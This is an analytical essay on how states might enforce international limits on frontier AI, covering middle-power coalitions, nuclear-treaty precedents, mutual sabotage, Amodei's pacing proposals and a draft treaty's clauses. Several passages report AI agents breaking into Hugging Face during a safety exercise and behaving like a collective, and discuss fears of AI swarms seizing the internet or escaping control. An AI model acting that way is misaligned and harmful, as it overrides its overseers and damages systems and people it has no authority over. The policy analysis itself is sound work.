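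### Could third states reduce the danger without the superpowers?

The third premise is hard to believe while the two leading countries stay outside the coalition. One response is to apply pressure that doesn't need their consent. LaForge and Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on mandatory testing and independent audits. Aguirre wants every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements (*Statement*, Future of Life Institute, 2026).

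Suppose a company earns 100 worldwide, including 4 in each coalition country, and the tests and audits the coalition wants would cost it 10. If two countries require them, leaving those markets costs the company 8, so it leaves. If a third joins, leaving costs 12, so the company complies. Unless a third follows, the first two countries lose a useful product and the company still avoids the tests and audits. Visible, shared fear could help by making each government more confident that the others will act. But of the five non-European countries that LaForge and Orr name, only South Africa signed the September call.

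The threat of losing market access also works only on what a company wants to sell. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a safety exercise with no customer involved, so a rule that covered only products on the market wouldn't have applied to them. A government's military laboratory may sell nothing. And when a company releases a model that anyone can download, shutting the company out of a market does little to remove the model from it. Market access could also depend on how a company trains and tests its models internally, but inspectors would then need access to the company, probably in a country whose government opposes the scheme.

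eva b describes a more ambitious plan on the forum LessWrong. It comes from the researchers who coined the "Vassal's Wager", and it would have middle powers sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without assuming that the superpowers will cooperate at first.

The other approach is to include the superpowers. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" between the United States and China, and would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". This aim partly explains why Britain didn't sign the September call. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that Britain and France preferred to lead their own initiative.

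Gopal and Manjunath think Britain has the technical expertise to act as a broker. Its AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model in April. But that access depends on an American company's goodwill, and Wilkinson and colleagues say the British government is intent on attracting American investment and aligning its business rules more closely with America's. Beijing may therefore not see Britain as an honest broker.

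Gopal and Manjunath cite the Cold War as a precedent. In 1962 eight non-aligned countries put forward a compromise at the disarmament talks in Geneva, and a treaty that banned most nuclear tests followed in 1963. The precedent is encouraging because atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout over everyone, so the danger was shared. Yet the treaty allowed the superpowers to test underground, and they went on developing their weapons. They had also just come close to nuclear war over Cuba, which probably did more than the compromise to move them toward a treaty.

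### Who would pay?

A country that joined a serious coalition might lose access to AI and also face retaliation. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* advises middle powers to seek guaranteed access to frontier models first. Many poorer countries also put access to computing power and data ahead of regulation, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. A government with these priorities will hesitate to threaten the companies it hopes to buy from.

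Middle powers risk retaliation. The Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* (2026) argues that Washington used to let middle powers go their own way even when it disagreed, but now punishes them for it. Trump imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court and threatened Canada with a 100% tariff if it went ahead with a trade deal with China. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) warns that both superpowers may try to thwart joint action by middle powers. It predicts that middle powers will cooperate in shifting groups on particular projects, because their interests and values differ too much for a united front.

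*How to survive a predatory world order*, in the Hindustan Times, says Brazil, South Africa and India aren't sure who appointed Canada to lead them. South Africa did sign the call that Finland and Norway led, so the choice of leader may affect whether countries join.

The same article describes how European leaders stood firm when Trump threatened to take Greenland and to impose tariffs on anyone who objected. They backed Denmark and prepared countermeasures. Trump gave up the demand for ownership and settled for a security pact. The Europeans were defending an ally's territory against a specific threat, and turmoil in financial markets helped them. They would find it harder to hold out together against a danger with no date and no obvious culprit.

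Singapore's two statements give a sense of how much a country's signature means when enforcement could hurt its interests. In September, Wong endorsed human control of AI because the risks cross borders. In November, when Singapore had to respond to the American chip rule, its government talked about the country's standing as a business hub. The government may well have thought the rule had nothing to do with the risks Wong had cited.

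### Do warnings of shared danger persuade voters?

Governments that make sacrifices for safety will eventually have to defend them to their voters. An early experiment gives some reason to doubt that warnings alone will win voters' support. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, surveyed about 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and told all of them that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short news articles. One said that America had to invest heavily to stay ahead, another that the race could lead to nuclear war, and the third that it could lead to a loss of control over AI, with an appeal to common humanity.

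Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. The article on nuclear war lowered agreement with the first statement by a fraction of a point on a five-point scale. Otherwise the articles made little difference, and none clearly increased support for cooperation. The warning about losing control, which comes closest to the catastrophe belief, had no clear effect on either answer.

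Many people also agreed with both statements, as if the United States could race and cooperate at once. The article on war made readers more likely to see a conflict between the two. A message may therefore need to explain why racing is dangerous, because people who are told only about a common danger can still support an arms build-up.

The experiment is old, though, and was run before AI agents had broken into anything. It also tested only one brief article in one country, the leader in AI. People in Kenya or Malaysia might respond differently, because they have no lead to give up. To learn whether fear would sustain enforcement there, researchers would have to tell people the price of enforcement, for example by asking whether they would support sanctions against a violator if the sanctions made chips and cloud services 10% more expensive.

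### Would limits keep latecomers down?

Even thoroughly frightened voters and ministers may reject a rule that leaves their country permanently behind. India has objected to nuclear rules on these grounds for more than half a century. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons and asked all others to promise never to acquire them. Gopal and Manjunath recall that India refused to sign because the treaty divided the world into haves and have-nots, and predict that an AI regime with the same flaw will fail for the same reason.

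A cap on training can create such a division even if it is the same for everyone. Suppose A has already trained models with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, C has never used more than 10<sup>22</sup>, and both accept a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>. C can make its training runs a hundred times larger than before, but they will still be a hundred times smaller than those A completed before the treaty. If A may keep its old models, C can expect A's advantage to last as long as the cap does.

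Gopal and Manjunath suggest that Xi may have been unwilling to regulate AI because he thought it would lock in the American lead. That is a guess, though it fits his complaint about one country's "solo performance". American critics fear the opposite. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that many countries are working together to hold back American AI, and that if the United States accepted limits, others would use the chance to catch up or overtake it.

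These fears rest on different assumptions about who would comply. The cap protects the American lead if everyone obeys it, but destroys that lead if only the United States does. Strict inspections would therefore at least partly answer McBride and Thierer, but they would strengthen India's complaint, because a latecomer couldn't catch up by secretly evading the cap.

The usual reply is that an agreement can share the benefits of AI as well as limit its dangers. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes an international agency that would support safety standards and help spread the gains more fairly, without licensing every model. Gopal and Manjunath would exempt countries from punitive chip export controls if they sign and accept inspection. The September call goes less far, asking governments not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

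How well this works depends on what the latecomer wants. If C wants better hospitals and higher crop yields, A can share models that help with both, and C loses little by accepting the cap. If C wants to be safe from A, access that A can withdraw at any moment can't replace having its own capability. Fear of catastrophe also limits what A can share, because an enforcer afraid of AI-designed pathogens can't give every government a model capable of designing them. An equal limit on future training can't undo a lead that one state already has. The leader would have to give up or share some of what it has built, or everybody would have to adopt the cap before the gap became large.

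Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up the bomb would get help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined, so an unequal treaty can still attract a broad coalition. But the coalition lacked some of the states whose participation mattered most. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested its own. Holding out didn't always bring lasting penalties. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade, even though it still hadn't joined the treaty. An ambitious latecomer to AI could conclude that it too can stay out of an agreement and be accommodated later.

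### When almost any cost looks small

Fear of catastrophe can also make an enforcer frightening, because nearly any measure can seem proportionate if the alternative is extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a ban on large training runs. He argued that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban.

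Officials have reasoned in a similar way about other dangers. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney argued after the September 11 attacks that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain. A government following such a rule acts without regard to how likely the threat is, and outsiders can't predict how far it will go.

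Suppose B and C agree that T's project has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each of them would lose 100. Sanctions would stop the project half the time. An air strike would stop it 90% of the time, but it carries a 10% risk of a war in which each of them would lose 50. (These numbers are invented.) Compared with sanctions, the strike reduces C's expected loss from catastrophe by 0.4 × 0.06 × 100 = 2.4 but adds an expected loss of 5 from war, so C opposes it.

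B may also count the generations who would never be born, and so might put the loss from extinction at 1,000. The strike would then be worth 24 to B, far more than the 5 it would lose by striking, and B would favour it even if the chance of catastrophe were only 1.3%. B and C agree on the facts and share the fear that was supposed to unite them, but they disagree about how much else to risk because of it.

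C also has to consider that B might use force against it. If B is ready to bomb T's data centre, it may be ready to bomb a factory in C that supplies T, or to seize C's chips if an inspection goes badly. B can promise not to, but C knows that B will weigh keeping that promise against preventing the end of the world. A selfish enforcer may be easier to live with in this respect, since it will usually stop when the prize is not worth the coercion needed to win it.

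A government that really feared catastrophe would also have reasons for moderation. A nuclear war would be a shared catastrophe too. A strike that drove C and other suppliers out of the coalition might stop one project but leave nobody to help find the next, and the danger could last for decades. But these reasons persuade only a government that looks beyond the immediate crisis. A cabinet that believes a model will escape that night may not consider how a strike would affect its relations with memory-chip makers ten years later.

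## Can both fears support the same enforcement?

Most governments would worry both that T's illegal training run might succeed and that it might go wrong, and they can act against T without deciding which is likelier. In the earlier example, the project had a 10% chance of producing AI of overwhelming power (*s*). The chance that T would keep control of it (*c*) determined which danger was greater, but the two dangers added up to 10% whatever the value of *c*. Ministers who disagree about whether anyone can control such a system can therefore still agree to stop T.

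Holding both fears can also make an enforcer more willing to help its rival. If A feared only domination, it would refuse to teach T how to control its model. But if A fears both outcomes, and puts its losses at 60 and 100 as before, raising *c* from 20% to 80% cuts its expected loss from 9.2 to 6.8, because it replaces some of the risk of extinction with a risk of domination. A should therefore share what it knows, unless doing so would encourage T enough to raise *s* above about 13.5%.

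The ministers disagree, however, about A's own project. Those who think *c* is high believe the project gives A a good chance of winning, while those who think *c* is low believe A would be bringing disaster on itself.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman try to persuade the first group without disputing its premises. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that a state with these beliefs should be afraid to race.

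One reason is that the race could lead to war. If an American project could disable other countries' nuclear deterrents, China and Russia might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished, hoping to keep the conflict limited. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then they wouldn't be racing either. The United States might keep the project secret, but construction, energy use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival that couldn't steal the technology would have more reason to bomb the facilities.

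Loss of control is another reason. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its maker's army. Katzke and Futerman add that only a sudden leap in ability would give a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual improvement. But a sudden leap would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument shows only that it is more likely and worse if the racer's premises are true.

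Finally, like Amadori and colleagues, they warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower their fellow citizens, so winning the race could end liberal democracy in a country that had raced to protect it.

### Why little enforcement might be enough

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. The table compares their payoffs with those of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's racing states, which are in a prisoner's dilemma. (The published table of the trust dilemma seems to have two figures swapped. The version here follows the definition in the text.)

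| Outcome for one of the two states | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other state does, so each state needs a penalty to make it hold back. In the trust dilemma, a state wants to race only if it thinks the other will. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the state should hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 50%. The worse a race would be compared with restraint, the less confidence each side needs in the other, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect inspections would be enough.

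They also doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement. Once leaders understood the dangers, the prospect of war over a superintelligence project "may be enforcement enough". But the threat of war is itself a form of enforcement. On their account, frightened rivals would punish a violator without waiting for a treaty body.

Their optimism applies only to superintelligence. They expect control of AI in general to fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones and would see too many of a country's secrets. A superintelligence project should stand out because it needs enormous data centres and nobody's economy depends on it yet. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. The project may also look much like ordinary business, because AI companies hope to reach superintelligence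 by improving the models they already sell.

### A state that expects to win and keep control

Katzke and Futerman test their own claim with an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. The United States also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore races, because racing carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk.

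A treaty could change this decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. But if the United States were 99% sure of keeping control, the treaty would have to bring that chance below 1%. The more confident a state is in its own engineers, the stricter the enforcement it will demand against its rival. A state with a 1% threshold may reject any inspections that its rival could tolerate.

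The example also assumes that the United States gains nothing from winning except safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values winning at *g* and losing control at −100. Even if China were certain to hold back, the United States would race if 0.9*g* were more than 10, or *g* above about 11. If racing also carried a 10% chance of a war that it valued at −50, *g* would have to be above about 17. A state that values winning more than that is in a prisoner's dilemma after all, and only a penalty will stop it from racing.

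The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is more persuasive to governments that race out of fear than to a leader who thinks winning would bring enormous benefits and trusts his own laboratories. Such a leader is also the most likely to finish first.

### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals could restrain even that leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state that bids for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of its AI. They expect the rivals to try to wreck the project, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by striking its data centres. Since each superpower can do this to the other, neither should expect a bid to succeed. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

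This kind of deterrence doesn't require good motives. Each power can want dominance for itself, as long as it fears the other's dominance enough to act. It also restrains both powers, which matters to a third state that expects to lose whichever power wins. C would get some protection from both A and T without having to trust either.

However, it would do little for legitimacy. T would not have broken a rule it had accepted, and A would act on its own intelligence, with no neutral body to confirm that T was making a bid. There is also no agreed definition of a bid. If A fears falling behind, almost any improvement in T's models could look like the start of one, and sabotage could become an easy way to hold back a competitor. C could object to all this and still be unable to stop it, so its silence would not imply approval.

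Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that mutual sabotage would be stable. It works only if each side can see the other's progress and interfere in time. Security at the leading projects would have to keep out terrorists and criminals but still let in foreign spies and saboteurs. This may be possible while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but might not be if the technology changes. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under the coordinated halt to frontier AI that they prefer. They also credit the halt, but not mutual sabotage, with international legitimacy. These ratings are their own judgements, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a halt. Even so, they think mutual sabotage might lead to a proper agreement with inspections if the two sides could find a way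 to promise not to attack.

Amodei argues almost the opposite of Hendrycks and colleagues. In a podcast interview summarised in The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*, he said that two countries with equally powerful AI would be less stable than two nuclear powers, because each might believe it could win a fight. Both arguments could be right, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe projects that a rival can still wreck, while Amodei describes finished systems. If so, deterrence would have to work before either side finished, and would provide little security afterwards.

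### Two rivals guarding a privilege

The United States and the Soviet Union together enforced a rule against the spread of nuclear weapons while preparing for war with each other. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this effort as collusion between the superpowers.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why rivals might collude. Suppose that a bomb in the hands of one superpower's ally benefits that superpower by 2 and harms the other by 5. Each is tempted to let an ally build one, but if both do, each ends up 3 worse off than if both had refused. Both therefore gain from a deal in which each restrains its own allies, even if they don't like each other or trust each other in anything else.

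The rule against spreading nuclear weapons preserved the superpowers' privilege, because it let them keep their arsenals and stopped weaker countries from acquiring a means to resist them. It also made the world safer, since fewer governments could start a nuclear war or lose a bomb. Each superpower could support it for either reason. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament talks in Geneva. Ten years later a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressured South Africa into abandoning the site.

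Many other states accepted the rule that the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted because they feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted their own. Much of Europe, on both sides of the Iron Curtain, wanted to be sure that West Germany would never have nuclear weapons, and West Germany's neighbours benefited from its signature whatever Moscow's motives were. American allies could also rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and some knew that building their own would put that protection at risk.

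The non-nuclear states obtained other concessions besides help with nuclear energy and the promise of disarmament talks. Several feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors, except for plants with direct significance for national security. The treaty would run for only 25 years at first, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain told the Security Council that they would seek immediate help for any non-nuclear member that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons.

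This is the best historical evidence that mixed motives can sustain enforcement for decades. But the superpowers reduced only the danger from other countries, and built tens of thousands more warheads themselves after 1968. The most dangerous AI projects are likely to be American or Chinese, so a similar bargain, in which the two countries kept everyone else below a cap and raced each other above it, would preserve their privilege and leave most of the danger in place. India's complaint about the nuclear treaty would apply to it with more force. Middle powers would also have less reason to accept it, because they would usually have no neighbour's project to fear.

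### Slowing down from in front

A leader can also try to slow AI without giving up its lead. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026), Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that this was impossible because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the same panel that a slowdown would require coordination, and that the United States and China "vitally needed" to cooperate on safety standards.

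By September Amodei had changed his mind. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), both about catastrophe. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

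He proposes three steps, which need not come in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and compliance can be verified. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

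Amodei hopes to gain time for this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. His reason, quoted in *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026), is that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

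Chip restrictions can serve a safety plan as well as the leader's own interests. If the leader is seven months ahead and the follower keeps going at full speed, the leader can take at most seven extra months to reach a dangerous level of capability and still get there first. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A leader that refuses to fall behind therefore needs either a lead of a year or two or a rival that slows down as well. Anthropic proposes such a lead in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, which says that tighter export controls and action against the copying of American models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The paper adds that this would also help talks with Chinese experts on safety.

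Here the two fears conflict. A longer lead gives more time for safety if China won't slow down, but the measures that lengthen the lead make China less willing to slow down. Only the second route, in which China slows down too, can gain more time than the lead allows.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the leader has more room to slow down than this suggests, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models and copying methods that have already worked. The article puts China about 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, and might not require an agreement with Beijing.

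If that is right, the United States could act on its fear of catastrophe immediately and alone. It would not have to punish treaty breaches or need other countries to trust its motives. But a Chinese project would still reach the dangerous level eventually, so the slowdown would postpone the question of enforcement.

How a rival interprets such a slowdown would depend on its form. ChinaTalk considers limits on inputs, such as computing power, and longer safety tests before release. Input limits would shrink the United States' lead, which makes them a fairly credible sign of restraint. Longer tests might even widen the lead, because American laboratories would keep improving models that Chinese companies could no longer study. Beijing might therefore be unable to tell whether a long safety test was cover for a secret head start.

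### What Beijing heard

The Global Times editorial on Amodei's essay called the essay a "Cold War playbook". NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial as saying that the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI, keep American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global governance. The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so it used the fear of catastrophe, which the essay had tried to raise, against the essay. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الصين تهاجم دعوات إبطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman said that scaremongering and malicious competition would only obstruct global governance. The article also observes that the United States and China now disagree about who may set the pace of AI as well as about chips.

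Chinese state media would probably have attacked any American proposal that included chip controls. But even a Chinese official who thought Amodei sincere would have reason to distrust his proposal. A slowdown that must preserve America's lead would end when China got close, so China could never catch up during it. China would therefore still face the danger of falling behind, which a verified mutual cap would greatly reduce. Complying might not even end the chip controls. The Soviets saw a similar flaw in Baruch's plan.

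Americans have made some of the same objections. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that democracies can't simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while seeking an overwhelming advantage from it. It asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and everything else. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke the conflict they were meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar point about Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

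Amodei's answer to the charge of contradiction is that a careful leader is safer than a careless one if careful engineering can make *c* high, and that a lead gives it time to be careful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on the sequel Amodei published later in the year, thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Anthropic is racing to superintelligence too, which gives others a reason to race, and its safety standards may be the best in the industry and still be far too low. Whether Amodei's two fears are consistent thus depends on *c*, which nobody knows.

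Anthropic may also have a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the rate of progress would suit the leading company even if its chief executive were not worried about botnets. The commitment to embedded evaluators is better evidence of his sincerity, because it binds Anthropic before anyone else has agreed to it. But it is weak evidence about the United States, since a company can't promise restraint on its government's behalf.

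The day after the essay appeared, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and said that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", NDTV reports. Officials in Beijing then had both Trump's and Amodei's explanations of what the American lead was for, and only Trump could decide what to do with the chip controls.

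## Which terms would make enforcement acceptable to targets and third states?

A treaty can take away the decisions that a self-serving enforcer would abuse, even though it can't change Washington's reasons for wanting to keep its lead and Beijing can't verify them. It could bind the enforcer to the same limits as the target, let an independent party determine whether there was a breach, and stop any one power from deciding alone. It could also aim sanctions at conduct, state how the target can have them lifted, compensate third states, and share access to safe AI. Most of these terms require the enforcer to give something up. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to show which terms people who fear a catastrophe would include and which they would leave out.

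### The same limits for the enforcer

A cap that also binds A gives targets and third states less reason to suspect that A simply wants to win, but A must give up the models it could have built. A may lose less than it seems, because, as ChinaTalk points out, each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. If each step takes four times as much (an invented figure), a company that gives up half its computing power falls only half a step behind.

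A could also stop training and still earn money from AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, that the government could require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models.

To convince T, A would have to let outsiders check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier AI companies. They could walk around the premises and read messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but couldn't operate anything. This would expose many of A's commercial secrets to its main rival. C would have no inspectors of its own and would have to rely on the two rivals to report each other.

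The draft treaty's cap applies to everyone, but foreign inspectors would get less physical access to sensitive facilities. These would presumably include A's military data centres, which C would most want inspected. Scher and colleagues concede that this reduced access could damage the agreement if states think it unfair.

### A limit on the factories

Another way to bind everyone is to restrict what chip factories make. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that more than two dozen researchers published a working paper in early October 2026 proposing a "hardwired" pause. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the paper, summarise the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an essay that Mint published in English. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, and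 owners would gradually retire the old chips. The three researchers think the pause could last a decade or more.

The plan depends on there being few producers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and that three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. It also says that nobody today could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips.

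A production halt would be more convincing than a promise not to train, because A could break the promise overnight but would need time to restart production, and other states would probably notice the restart.

But the halt would not remove A's existing advantage. Suppose A owns 10 million training chips and T owns 2 million, and a fifth of each side's remaining chips wear out every year. After five years A has about 3.3 million and T about 660,000, so A still has five times as many. Eichengreen and colleagues say that countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough census of existing chips. They also warn that the developers of today's frontier models could become monopolists.

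Someone would have to approve the models that the new chips may run. If A did this, other countries could end up buying hardware that runs only A's models. The essay suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared work. These would reassure C only if its own scientists were allowed to use them.

### Who decides that T broke the rules?

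Under the draft, any member may raise a concern about T. T has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can go to the Executive Council, which may order an inspection. T must then open the site within 24 hours to inspectors whom both T and the accuser have approved. If the Council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make T give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres.

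The draft agreement presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the target intended. This saves time, but it treats a careless member the same as a reckless one.

The Council, at first just the United States and China, acts only by consensus. This protects a target state from a finding that only one member wants, but it also means that the Council can't find against either member without its consent.

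The draft also lets any member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without waiting for the Council's finding, though hardly any member could take them against a superpower. Other members promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if that review also needs consensus, as the general rule suggests, the United States or China could block any criticism of its own air strike.

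C could find signs of great-power control in several other clauses.

| Clause in the draft | How C could read it |
|---|---|
| Medium-sized training runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Either superpower can stop research that the treaty allows |
| The technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China | Two governments can study everyone's AI industry |
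| Sales of chipmaking equipment between members need the Council's consent | The superpowers decide who may build a chip industry |
| The Council alone adopts amendments | C's obligations can change without its consent |
| A state that leaves must remove or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment | C can leave only by giving up the industry that makes it important |

Scher and colleagues justify this design by arguing that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly. They expect that states with leverage over AI development may join the Council later, so C could demand a seat before it signs.

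More seats would make consensus harder, though, so a larger Council would need a different voting rule. If each member has an independent 10% chance of blocking a well-founded decision, a two-member Council would approve it 81% of the time and a five-member Council only 59%.

One such term is the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule, which Scher and colleagues did not copy when they modelled their inspections on the Convention. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A superpower could hardly block an inspection of itself under this rule. But no member asked for an inspection under this rule in the Convention's first 25 years, so even a good voting rule may go unused.

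A treaty could also separate fact-finding from punishment. A panel of scientists would decide whether T broke the cap, and a wider council would decide how to respond. A superpower might insist on a veto over the use of force, but it could give up its veto over the panel's findings. C would then at least know whether the accusation was true. The risk for A is that the panel might one day find against it, and a superpower that can't accept this may refuse to join.

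### Punishing conduct, with a way out

The draft's best protections against a self-serving enforcer are in its rules on Protective Actions. A state may not use these actions as a pretext to take territory, change a regime or extract resources. It must publish a statement of the action's purpose, the assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. The statement would help reduce the fear that demands will grow once the target starts to comply, as Iraq's experience after 1991 suggested they might.

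However, these rules do not apply to the economic sanctions that should normally come first, so A could cut off T's chip supply without telling T how to restore it. Extending the required statement to sanctions would be easy, but A would lose some leverage, and T might comply, wait, and start again with the same engineers. A could reduce this risk by lifting half the sanctions when T deletes the model and the rest after two years of clean inspections.

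The treatment of states that stay out fits less well with the idea of punishing conduct. Members would normally refuse to sell these states AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need authorisation to sell them even other fairly modern chips, such as those in ordinary smartphones. A poor country that had never trained a large model would therefore face a penalty for not joining, even if it did nothing dangerous.

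The ozone treaty did not penalize non-members that obeyed its limits and could prove it. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan, which could declare itself bound and accept inspections without becoming a member. An AI treaty could offer every non-member the same arrangement, but some states would then have less reason to join and share the costs.

### When should the limits themselves end?

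Even if the sanctions have an end date, the target state may worry that the cap doesn't. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that sets out the conditions for ending the treaty. Their terms on ending mainly cover states that want to leave early.

Finke proposes judging any condition for raising the cap by whether it tracks the real danger, is unambiguously met or unmet, respects national sovereignty, and has worked in earlier treaties. These standards conflict. A rule that the cap rises after several years without AI accidents would be easy to check. But a good record under the cap is weak evidence of what would happen without it, and a state that wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

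The choice also depends on the gap between the leader and the follower, which Finke puts at about seven months. He thinks a larger gap would let the parties choose conditions that track the danger more closely but are harder to verify, provided the leader cares most about risk.

This is probably because such conditions invite arguments, and a leader with a long head start can wait for them to be settled and still be ahead. Suppose the two states argue for 12 months about whether safety research has advanced enough, and the follower resumes training at once while the leader waits. If the leader began seven months ahead, it ends up about five months behind. If it began two years ahead, it is still a year ahead. The follower worries instead that a vague condition might let the leader declare the danger over whenever it suits the leader.

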